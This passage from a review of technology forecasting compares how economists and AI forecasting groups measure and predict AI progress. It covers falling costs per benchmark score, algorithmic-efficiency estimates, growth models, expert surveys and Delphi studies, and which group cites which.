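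The cost of running a model on a test is the number of tokens it reads and writes, multiplied by the price per token. Counting tokens matters because newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a new model charges a fifth as much per token but uses ten times as many tokens, the test costs twice as much.

For each test, they fitted the regression

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + ε

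Here t is the date in years and ε is a random error. The logit of a score is the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer, score/(1 − score), so a rise from 90% to 93% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 60%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost for a fixed score. The equation is a generalised Moore's law adjusted for quality. Like METR's trend line, it treats the errors as independent.

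The table shows the factor by which the price fell each year, with 90% intervals. "Best value" models are those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Open models are those anyone can download and run.

| Test | Best value, all | Best value, open | All models | All open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) | 1.2 (0.6–2.4) |
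| Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) | 2.7 (1.4–5.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | too few | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) | too few |

The headline result, that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, comes from the best-value models. Gundlach and colleagues chose these because a sensible buyer would ignore the rest. This makes sense for measuring what a buyer can get, but the filter also excludes models that failed to improve on earlier ones, which makes progress look faster. Without the filter, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score among open models fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and the uncertainty interval includes a price increase. The team suggest that developers of the other models had other goals, such as speed.

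The record is also short. If price shocks persist, as they do for most products Farmer and Lafond studied, error in the estimated rate will add more uncertainty to any forecast more than 19 months ahead than all new shocks combined.

### Cheaper models and costlier frontiers

Reaching a given score gets cheaper over time, but the cost of running the best model on each test has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because the best models use far more computation. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

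Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the rise in scores came from higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, the odds of a right answer among best-value models multiplied by 3.7 a year, or by 2.0 with cost held constant. A score of 50% would rise to 79% in a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second. Higher spending made much less difference on the other two tests. The researchers suggest that those scores gained more from reinforcement learning, which does not directly make a model more expensive to use.

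This supports part of the sceptics' case about AI trends. Record scores rise partly because the technology improves and partly because people pay more per answer, and spending cannot grow several-fold a year forever. But it is uncertain how much each contributes. When the team looked only at the seven models that had set records on GPQA Diamond, controlling for cost made no difference. The later models in that group also cost more, which makes the effects of cost and date hard to separate. Nagy and colleagues had the same problem when they put time and cumulative production in one formula.

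Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly price fall is much higher, from 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. Epoch AI compared prices per token, which misses the growing number of tokens that models use. Its data also began earlier, when prices may have been falling unusually fast. Finally, the MIT team had almost ten times as many models for each test.

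The two groups agree that prices fall fastest at high levels of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the MIT team found that prices fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest band of scores and by a factor of 1.7 in the lowest. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which level of performance a single average should represent.

### The production function for ideas

A falling price does not show what caused the fall. Economists who study growth use a production function for ideas, a formula that relates the output of research to the people, equipment and existing knowledge that go into it. In the version that AI researchers most often use,

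new ideas per year = B × A^θ × S^γ × C^β

A is the existing stock of ideas, S is research labour, C is capital such as laboratory equipment or computers, and B is a constant. The exponent γ gives the percentage gain in output from 1% more research labour, and β does the same for capital. If θ is above zero, earlier discoveries make new ones easier. If θ is below one, ideas still get harder to find in the sense that a larger stock needs more research effort to grow by the same percentage. With θ at 0.5, a fourfold increase in A halves A's growth rate unless labour or capital also increases.

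Progress settles at a constant rate when the inputs grow steadily:

growth of A = (γ × growth of S + β × growth of C) / (1 − θ)

In a hypothetical example, θ is 0.5, γ is 0.3 and β is 0.15. If research labour grows by 10% a year and computing capital by 40%, ideas grow by (0.03 + 0.06)/0.5, or 18% a year. A plot of the results would show a generalised Moore's law. If the growth of computing capital fell to 10% a year, ideas would grow by only 9% a year, even though the underlying science had not changed.

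In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and three other economists calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Moore's law looked steady partly because the industry kept hiring more researchers, so the trend alone didn't show how much the effort had grown.

### A joint study of AI research

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson estimated the production function for research that uses deep learning, the training of large neural networks. They wanted to learn how economic growth would change if scientists in other fields adopted deep learning.

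The project linked the two research communities closely. All three authors gave MIT FutureTech as their affiliation. Nicholas Emery-Xu was also in the economics department of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Tamay Besiroglu was also a co-founder of Epoch AI. Open Philanthropy funded the work, and Emery-Xu received additional support from his university and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The authors thank Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, and its researcher Ege Erdil, as well as Tom Davidson, who had forecast the speed of AI progress for Open Philanthropy. The paper later appeared in *Research Policy*, where Farmer and Lafond had published. Research Professional News reported the result in *AI can produce huge benefits in R&D efficiency, finds study* (2024).

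Their data covered 151 image-processing models published between 2012 and 2021. The estimates used 96 results for recognising what a picture shows and 40 for locating objects in it. They measured capital by each model's computing cost, which they estimated with a method developed by Sevilla and others. They measured output as the gain in the odds of a right answer over the standard models of the time. For example, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 84% moves the odds from 4 to 5.25, a gain of 31%.

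Research labour was the hardest input to measure, because an hour of an experienced scientist's work may be worth several of a beginner's. The team trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict each paper's citations and journal rank from its authors' records. The network had to compress those records into a single number, which the team used to measure skilled labour. On papers outside the training set, this number explained more than 55% of the variation in these outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as earlier citations.

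Besiroglu and colleagues then compared models published in the same year, assuming their developers could draw on the same ideas. With both tasks combined, β was between 0.145 and 0.176 and γ between 0.278 and 0.298. A research team that doubled its computing would therefore make about 11% to 13% more progress, and one that doubled its skilled labour about 21% to 23% more.

In a competitive market, a research organisation would spend the fraction β/(β + γ) of its budget on computing. Estimates of that fraction for the two tasks, separately and together, range from 29% to 44%. Academic science and engineering in the United States spent about 6% of its research budget on equipment and software in 2020, and few fields spent more than 20%.

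This matters for growth because a country can build computers faster than it can train scientists. Better ideas raise output, higher output pays for more capital, and more capital helps to produce further ideas. Besiroglu and colleagues put this loop into a standard growth model, in which the long-run growth rate of ideas is

(β + γ)/(1 − β − θ) × population growth

They took θ as 0.5 and γ as 0.4 from earlier studies. The lower combined estimate, a capital share of 34%, then implies a β of 0.21. If the population grows by 1% a year, productivity grows by 0.61/0.29 × 1%, or 2.1%, a year, which matches their result. The higher combined estimate gives 2.4%. American productivity grew by an average of 1.2% a year from 1948 to 2021, so they concluded that the widespread use of deep learning in research could raise that growth rate by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

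The forecast depends heavily on θ, which the team did not estimate from their own data. If θ were 0, the same capital share would give growth of only 0.8%. The relative gain is less sensitive to θ. Growth would be 2.3 times as fast as the model gives for a capital share of 6% if θ is 0.5, and 1.8 times as fast if θ is 0.

A larger doubt is whether the estimates describe cause and effect, because laboratories with more computing power may have other advantages that a measure based on citations misses. The team also had data only from image processing, and they acknowledge that researchers in that field have unusually plentiful labelled data, which may raise the return to computing. Biologists who must run an expensive experiment for each data point might gain less from computing. The team expects firms to create the missing data where the problem is valuable enough.

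### How fast algorithms improve

Applying the production function to AI itself requires a measure of A. Researchers usually use algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. AI forecasters have studied it for more than a decade. In 2013, the year before she co-founded AI Impacts, Katja Grace compared six areas of computing, including chess and machine learning, and found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. In 2020, OpenAI researchers reported that the compute needed to match AlexNet's 2012 results had halved every 16 months.

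Later estimates showed faster progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, compares four of them. According to the paper, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that the compute needed for a given image-recognition score halved every 9 months. In 2024, Anson Ho, Thompson and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, found a halving time of 8.4 months across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023.

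In 2025, Thompson, Hans Gundlach and others at MIT took a more direct approach, retraining old model designs with and without particular improvements and projecting the differences to the scale of the largest models. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, such as the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The remaining factor of about 2.6 came from changes that help equally at every scale.

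The price study gives a more recent estimate of algorithmic progress, a factor of 3.2 a year on GPQA Diamond. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that competition keeps the price of open models close to the cost of the hardware, so they attributed any fall in price beyond the fall in hardware costs to better algorithms. For the hardware, they used an Epoch AI finding that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, but they treated it as a 30% fall in cost. It is actually a 23% fall, which would raise the algorithmic factor to 3.5, a small change compared with the estimate's uncertainty interval.

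| Estimate | Period | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, image recognition | from 2012 | 2.5 times | 1.4–8 |
| Ho and colleagues, language models | 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 |
| MIT retraining study, all gains | 2012–2023 | 2.2 times | not reported |
| MIT retraining study, gains at any scale | 2012–2023 | 1.1 times | not reported |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | 2024–2025 | 3.2 times | 1.5–6.8 |

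Most of these figures are close to one another, and some of the same people worked on several of them. The exception, 1.1, measures something different. A university laboratory that trained a small model of fixed size in 2012 and again in 2023 would have gained little from better methods, while a company that greatly expanded its training runs would have gained a lot. If this is right, forecasters cannot treat compute and algorithms as separate trends and multiply them together. A slowdown in spending on compute would also slow the gains from algorithms, because many of those gains appear only at larger scale.

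In another joint paper, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin of Epoch AI and Joel Becker of METR attributed 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons to better algorithms and the rest to more compute, according to Tadepalli. When progress is measured with a separate capability index, the share attributed to algorithms is 52%.

### Models of AI and the economy

Epoch AI used such estimates to build *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy. It is an integrated assessment model, a type best known from climate economics. The most famous one is DICE, which Nordhaus, the critic of experience curves, built in the early 1990s. In DICE, production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming damages production, which slows growth. In GATE, investment buys compute and better algorithms, which allow AI to do more kinds of work. This automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for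 more investment, which speeds up growth. Users can change the model's assumptions on a website, such as how easily AI can replace human labour. Epoch AI warns that the model treats algorithmic progress as a single number and so misses gains that differ with scale. The MIT retraining study found that most gains are of this kind.

Tadepalli used the production function to ask whether AI progress could sustain itself. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, AI systems that do AI research speed up progress while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay the same. This requires, among other things, that each doubling of total research effort at least double the efficiency of AI models. Otherwise each round of improvement enables less research than the next round needs.

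Tadepalli estimated this return as the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli averaged the four efficiency estimates, with half the weight on the price study, and got a growth rate of 0.92 a year in natural logarithms. Staff at leading AI companies grew at a rate of 0.86, so the return is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, just above the threshold. From the MIT retraining study, Tadepalli counted only the gains that apply at every scale, and counting all of them would raise the return to about 1.2.

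The other condition is that AI learns to do new kinds of research tasks quickly enough that the tasks left to humans don't hold back progress. Tadepalli estimated this from METR's time horizons and found it easier to meet. In simulations that varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli does not treat this figure as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak and the model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments.

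In the simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The available staff numbers start in late 2022, the prices in April 2024 and most of the compute data in 2012, so the return of 1.07 comes from dividing a growth rate from one period by a growth rate from another.

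## Expert surveys and Delphi studies

Both communities also forecast by asking experts, which is often the only option when a technology has no long record to extrapolate. AI forecasting groups have surveyed thousands of AI researchers. Most of the evidence on the accuracy of expert forecasts comes from energy research, where specialists' cost forecasts are old enough to check against actual costs.

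### Expert forecasts of energy costs

In an expert elicitation, researchers ask each specialist for a central estimate of some quantity, such as the cost of a battery in 2030, and a range that will probably contain the true value. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that past reviews found many expert forecasts inaccurate and seriously overconfident. Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow, so the true value falls outside their 90% ranges more than one time in ten.

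In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues compared expert forecasts with those of four models based on Wright's law or Moore's law. Rupert Way also worked on the Oxford forecasts of energy costs. The team made model forecasts from various past years, using the data available at the time, and compared both kinds of forecast with actual costs in 2019. They could do this for only six energy technologies, and no forecast extended more than ten years ahead.

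The models' median forecasts were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, and the models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained it much more often, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre. But for five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both methods were higher than the actual cost, so progress was faster than either had predicted. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by government policies and by social and market forces.

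A shared cause also means the five results are not independent tests. The researchers warned against concluding that models beat experts in general. They also forecast the costs of ten technologies in 2030. The experts again mostly gave narrower ranges than the models, though the experts' ranges had missed more often in the test.

Experts were even further off on batteries. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. But solar panels and batteries are famous successes, and forecasters have been too optimistic about other technologies, such as nuclear power.

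Experts may do better if researchers ask them about a technology's design instead of its cost. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2024), Sievert and colleagues asked specialists to rate how complex a technology's parts were and how much each installation had to be customised. They used the cost records of similar technologies to turn these ratings into a rate of improvement. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs.

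### AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has put the same main questions to AI researchers four times, most recently in December 2024, and published the results of that latest survey in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial publication Portfolio, describes the 2024 survey. Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa and others ran the 2023 edition.

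AI Impacts asks some researchers when machines, without human help, will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asks others when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance of each outcome.

| Survey | Answers analysed | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
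| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 survey.

To get these dates, Grace and her co-authors fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found where the average reached 50%, as described in their paper on the first survey. The dates are therefore not the median of the researchers' own dates. If one researcher thinks the chance by 2045 is 90% and another thinks it is 10%, the average reaches 50% in 2045, a date that neither would have given.

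The gap between the two questions is a framing effect, a difference in answers caused by how a question is asked. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job, so the predicted dates should be close together. Different researchers answered each question, so nobody had to reconcile the two answers. For the occupations question, AI Impacts first asked about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then about a job likely to be among the last to be automated. This sequence may have made respondents think of obstacles. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may contribute.

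Even in the latest survey, this gap is about three times the 19 years that the "every task" date has moved since 2016. A single date from these surveys is therefore not very informative on its own. Comparisons between editions are more useful because the wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2024, both dates moved earlier, by about 18 years for tasks and 66 years for occupations.

The "every task" date has moved earlier in every edition. If researchers had made full use of the available evidence each time, the date would sometimes have moved later. They may have underestimated the pace of progress from the start, as the energy experts did. But three revisions are not many, and the biggest came after a single surprise, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The sample also changed. The first two surveys went to authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the later ones to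 authors from six leading conferences and journals.

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the latest edition of its survey and got replies from about 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. A low response rate distorts results most when those who reply hold different views from those who don't. For the 2023 survey, Korzekwa and his co-authors found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This is reassuring about the traits they could check, but it doesn't show whether respondents and non-respondents held different opinions.

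Survey results also depend on who is invited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. If those researchers expect faster progress than others do, the survey's dates are too late.

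Some shorter-term forecasts can already be compared with events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint on the 2023 survey, reports at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment processing website from scratch, or download and fine-tune a language model by itself. Either task would take a skilled programmer hours or days. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of a working week suggests that AI reached these milestones early, though it is not a direct test of either.

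The latest forecasts are also in one sense out of date, because the researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Between those dates, the longest time horizon of any AI model rose from under an hour to roughly a working week.

The most quoted result comes from AI Impacts, which asked respondents for the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Averaging over three wordings of the question gave 18.2%, so wording seems to have mattered much less here than in the questions about dates. There is no record of past cases to check these estimates against.

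### A Delphi study on how to forecast AI

For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), most of them based at universities, used a Delphi study to write a research agenda, asking forecasters which questions and methods they should work on. They wanted experts with experience in economics, technology forecasting or AI forecasting, along with two people who had run scenario exercises on AI, but could find only 32 to invite.

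Fifteen of the 32 people contacted replied: five from universities, four from companies, four from nonprofits and two from governments. All 17 who did not reply had published on the subject, as had ten of the respondents. The other five respondents all helped to build forecasting platforms, such as prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The sample therefore leaned towards people who run forecasting projects.

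In the first round, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked four open questions, including which research questions and methods forecasters should prioritize. About 60% of the answers on methods favoured statistical modelling, about 25% human judgment and about 15% a mixture. The researchers merged similar answers into a list and put it in a shared document for anonymous discussion, which drew only two minor comments. In the second round, 12 of the 15 participants rated the items from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. Many used the option to skip items.

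| Method | Mean importance | Answers | Mean feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid methods (statistics plus judgment) | 4.52 | 6 | 3.78 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 6 | 4.40 |
| Delphi | 3.69 | 7 | 4.29 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 8 | 3.93 |
| Calibration training | 2.79 | 7 | 3.98 |

In a forecasting tournament, people compete to make the most accurate predictions. Calibration training teaches forecasters to match their stated confidence to how often they turn out to be right.

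Each importance score in the table rests on only six to eight answers, so most of the order is uncertain. Extrapolation scored 0.38 points higher than Delphi, which is less than the typical chance error for that difference (about 0.44 points, judging by the spread of the answers). Hybrid methods scored 1.53 points higher than tournaments, nearly three times the typical error for that difference, so this group probably preferred hybrid methods. The preference is more striking if the people who ran forecasting platforms were among those scoring, since they had the most reason to like tournaments and markets.

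Despite its name, the exercise also did not fully follow the Delphi method, in which experts normally see the group's answers and then revise their own. The experts saw a summary of the first round, but they scored the list only once and never saw each other's scores, so the averages reflect their separate first opinions.

The experts gave the highest importance rating (4.62) to the question of how to check AI forecasts against historical data or near-term progress, and rated it fairly feasible (3.84). They also considered the effectiveness of long-term forecasting important (4.10), but rated it the least feasible question (2.13) because such forecasts take a long time to test.

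A question about learning from older forecasting methods such as S-curves scored 4.29 for feasibility, the second-highest score, but 3.71 for importance, slightly below average. The participants apparently thought that AI forecasters could easily learn from the older field but didn't urgently need to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that the Santa Fe comparison of performance curves had shown that extrapolation worked for technology in general, but that there was no evidence it worked for AI.

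They did know of one successful AI forecast. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extrapolated from the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Unlike machine intelligence in general, the usual subject of AI surveys, chess had a widely accepted rating scale for both people and machines.

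A later Delphi study of AI was much larger and closer to the standard form. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study from MIT FutureTech, the group that used Epoch AI's data to measure the falling price of AI performance. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts came from 37 countries and rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025, revising their answers after reading each other's reasoning. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, by 2030. These forecasts are about harm, so they do not show whether the Delphi method predicts AI progress well.

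### The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, using a method that the experts in the 2020 Delphi study had rated near the bottom. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity and related trends. The institute rewarded them for accurate predictions and for arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate. Participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

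Some of the questions matched inputs to the Direct Approach, a model that Epoch AI released in May 2023. The model uses scaling laws to estimate how much training compute AI would need to transform the economy, then estimates when developers could afford that much, given the growth of spending, hardware performance and algorithmic progress. Rose Hadshar and the institute replaced Epoch AI's numbers with the tournament's forecasts, combining statistics with judgment.

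| Input or result | Epoch AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, in orders of magnitude a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.09–0.20 |
| The same, as a yearly factor | 1.6–4.5 | 1.4–1.7 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $60 million (2024) | $35 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Median date of transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |

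Over ten years, algorithmic progress would give a 100-fold gain at the superforecasters' highest rate and about a three-million-fold gain at Epoch AI's. Spending growth had the largest effect on the final date, followed closely by algorithmic progress.

The ranges are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI's are 80% intervals, while the tournament's run from the median forecast for the 5th percentile to the median for the 95th. The comparison also gives a different Epoch AI range for algorithmic progress, 0.35–0.75, in one place. The superforecasters' range lies entirely below both versions.

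Most later estimates of algorithmic progress are between 0.34 and 0.51 orders of magnitude a year, which is within Epoch AI's range and above both of the tournament's ranges. However, Epoch AI's staff helped produce some of these estimates, and the MIT retraining study's figure for gains at any scale is lower than anything the forecasters expected.

The forecasters were also answering a narrower question. The institute had asked them how much more efficiently a model could be trained on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, than AlexNet was in 2012. OpenAI had measured a 44-fold gain by 2019, about 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, and most of the forecasters expected slower progress after that. Some pointed out that nobody was sending new results to OpenAI's public list and that researchers might stop caring about efficiency on this test. The forecasters could have been right about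 ImageNet even if AI training methods in general improved much faster.

The spending forecasts look worse. The median forecasts for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 were $35 million and $60 million. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before the tournament closed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the model had cost more than $100 million to train. In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. That is faster than the top of the range in Epoch AI's model.

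The tournament's growth rates cover the whole period from 2024 to 2050, so a few fast years alone do not refute them. Growth has to slow, because a $60 million training run whose cost grew 2.4-fold a year until 2050 would cost thousands of times the world's annual output. But the forecasters expected it to slow much too soon. At 11% a year, a $35 million run would cost about $530 million in 2050. At 2.4-fold growth a year, a run that cost $60 million in 2023 would pass that figure in 2026.

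Like the energy experts, both superforecasters and experts in the tournament underestimated the pace of AI's progress in mathematics. In July 2025, AI models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The institute's review of the forecasting tournament that year found that superforecasters had given this about a 2% chance of happening by 2025, and experts about 9%.

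Epoch AI had an advantage because it chose its inputs at least six months later and used research published after the tournament closed. Hadshar could not say how much of the disagreement came from this. A fair comparison of extrapolation and judgment would give both the same information, as Meng and colleagues tried to do by starting their models from past years.

The forecasters did not believe the model's results, even when it used their own inputs. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median answer when the institute asked them directly was 3.75%. For the experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. The institute defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year, which has never happened. The model assumes that enough training compute will bring such growth, and most of the forecasters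 evidently doubted that. Their doubts are harder to test than their inputs because 2070 is decades away.

### The standing panel

Since 2025 the institute has also surveyed a standing panel of experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy et al., 2025) describes the panel, which includes computer scientists, economists and people from the technology industry. The institute compares their answers with those of the general public. AI Impacts surveys a new set of researchers each time, so when its results change, it cannot easily tell whether people have changed their minds or different people have replied. A standing panel avoids this problem if its members stay on it. The institute can also score the panel's short-term forecasts as events occur.

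Experts in the same survey can disagree widely. In one 2025 survey, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. The median alone does not show this spread.

The institute also misreported one of the panel's results. It described three possible states of AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked the experts what share of the panel would later choose each one as the best match to reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will. A forum writer called titotal pointed out the mistake,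 and according to a comment on the institute's post *Introducing LEAP*, the institute then changed both the report and the post to match the question.

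## Which side cites which

Reference lists give a rough test of whether two groups of researchers know each other's work. The table below is a hand check of only ten works, picked because they are prominent or close to the subject, and a different ten might give a different picture. Counting citations across thousands of papers in a bibliometric study would be more reliable. Some results may also be missing from a reference list because they came out too late to be cited.

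### Two academic reviews

Lafond's 2025 review of technology forecasting lists 70 works. One of them, the preprint on AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, comes from an AI forecasting group. None comes from Epoch AI or METR. Two more of the works are 2024 preprints on how well language models can forecast, one by Danny Halawi and colleagues and one by Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and two co-authors. The list also includes Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* and a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the largest AI models.

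METR's absence from the reference list of Lafond's review means little, because the working-paper version came out in April 2025, only a month after METR's first paper on time horizons. Epoch AI's absence is more informative, because its papers on training compute (2022) and algorithmic progress (March 2024) came out earlier and both measure how fast a technology changes. But Lafond set out to summarise a decade of work at Oxford, and he or Farmer co-wrote 14 of the 70 works cited, so the list leaves out much other research too.

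Tsai and colleagues ran their literature search on 12 October 2022, before METR existed as a separate organisation and months after Epoch AI's launch. Only one of the 25 studies they reviewed names AI among the technologies it forecasts. In that 2015 study, Smith and Agrawal predicted the number of AI patents, which measures inventors' activity rather than what AI can do. In other studies, researchers used machine learning as a forecasting tool, applying it to patents and to publications on robotics.

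One of the 25 studies is linked to an AI group. Jaime Sevilla, later the director of Epoch AI, wrote a 2020 preprint with Jess Riedel that extrapolated progress in quantum computing. It qualified because they had tested their method on data they had held back, which Tsai and colleagues required of every study. Tsai and colleagues read 327 studies in full and rejected 302 for lacking such a test or for describing their methods or data too vaguely. They would have rejected any paper that fitted a trend line and extended it without this test, however well known, including Epoch AI's 2022 paper on training compute.

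### What the AI groups cite

Kwa and colleagues cite 52 works, none about performance curves or experience curves. Their forecasting references include the 2018 OpenAI estimate of compute growth, five works by Epoch AI or its staff, and several reports from Open Philanthropy.

Kwa and colleagues did borrow from another old academic field, psychology. Psychologists use item response theory to design and score tests. It estimates each question's difficulty and each person's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Kwa and colleagues kept the theory's logistic curve but measured a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, rather than by how often AI models fail. They then extended the results with an ordinary regression.

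"Algorithmic progress in language models" (2024), by Ho and colleagues, is closer to the academic tradition. It estimates how quickly the compute needed for language models falls, and compares that rate with Moore's law and with earlier estimates for image recognition and other AI methods. It also uses "How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?" (2021), in which Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson traced the progress of many families of algorithms. Thompson is an author of both papers.

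All of these comparisons are within computing. Ho and colleagues concluded that language modelling is among the fastest-improving areas of algorithms, but the academic data would have allowed a wider comparison. Their halving time of 8.4 months is a fall of 0.99 a year in natural logarithms. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of transistors fell by 0.50 a year and the cost of DNA sequencing by 0.84. The comparison isn't exact, because Ho and colleagues measured compute and Farmer and Lafond measured money.

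*GATE*, Epoch AI's paper on its model of the economy, cites about 90 works, mainly on economic growth, labour markets and machine learning. At least a dozen are by Epoch AI or its staff, and none are by Wright, Nagy, Magee, or Farmer and Lafond. The paper cites a 2021 article by Nordhaus on whether information technology could cause runaway growth, but not his critique of experience curves. Epoch AI wrote it partly to explain AI engineering to economists and economics to AI researchers, and thanked the economists Tyler Cowen and Chad Jones for comments.

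The clearest use of performance-curve research comes from an economist's blog. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, a draft post he wrote after a conference called the Curve, Tom Cunningham (2025) recommends tracking AI's effects with measures of cost efficiency, such as transistors per chip and corn yield. These measures have improved steadily for decades, so they should start to improve faster if AI becomes useful. He cites Farmer and Lafond for past trends in 53 technologies and notes that their data stop in 2013.

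Cunningham uses academic data to look for AI's effect on other technologies, not to forecast AI. The random-walk model shows how much data this would take. If AI doubled the average yearly fall in the logarithm of solar panel prices from 0.10 to 0.20, the effect would take nine years to reach two standard errors from the old trend. This is because the average of m yearly changes has a standard error of K/√m, where K is 0.15 for solar panels, so the standard error after nine years is 0.05.

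With 50 independent products that behave like solar panels, the average change in a single year has a standard error of 0.15/√50, or about 0.02. The same speed-up would be nearly five standard errors, large enough to detect within a year. Pooling would help less in practice because real products share some shocks, as Meng and colleagues found for energy technologies. Even so, many products observed for a few years would show a general speed-up much sooner than one product could. Someone would first have to update the academic records.

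### Economists, statisticians and computer scientists

Researchers outside technology forecasting cite the AI groups more readily. The MIT study that retrained old language models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), cites the paper by Ho and colleagues and an Epoch AI web post about reasoning models. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) cites Epoch AI's 2022 paper on compute alongside work by growth economists such as Charles Jones and Dale Jorgenson.

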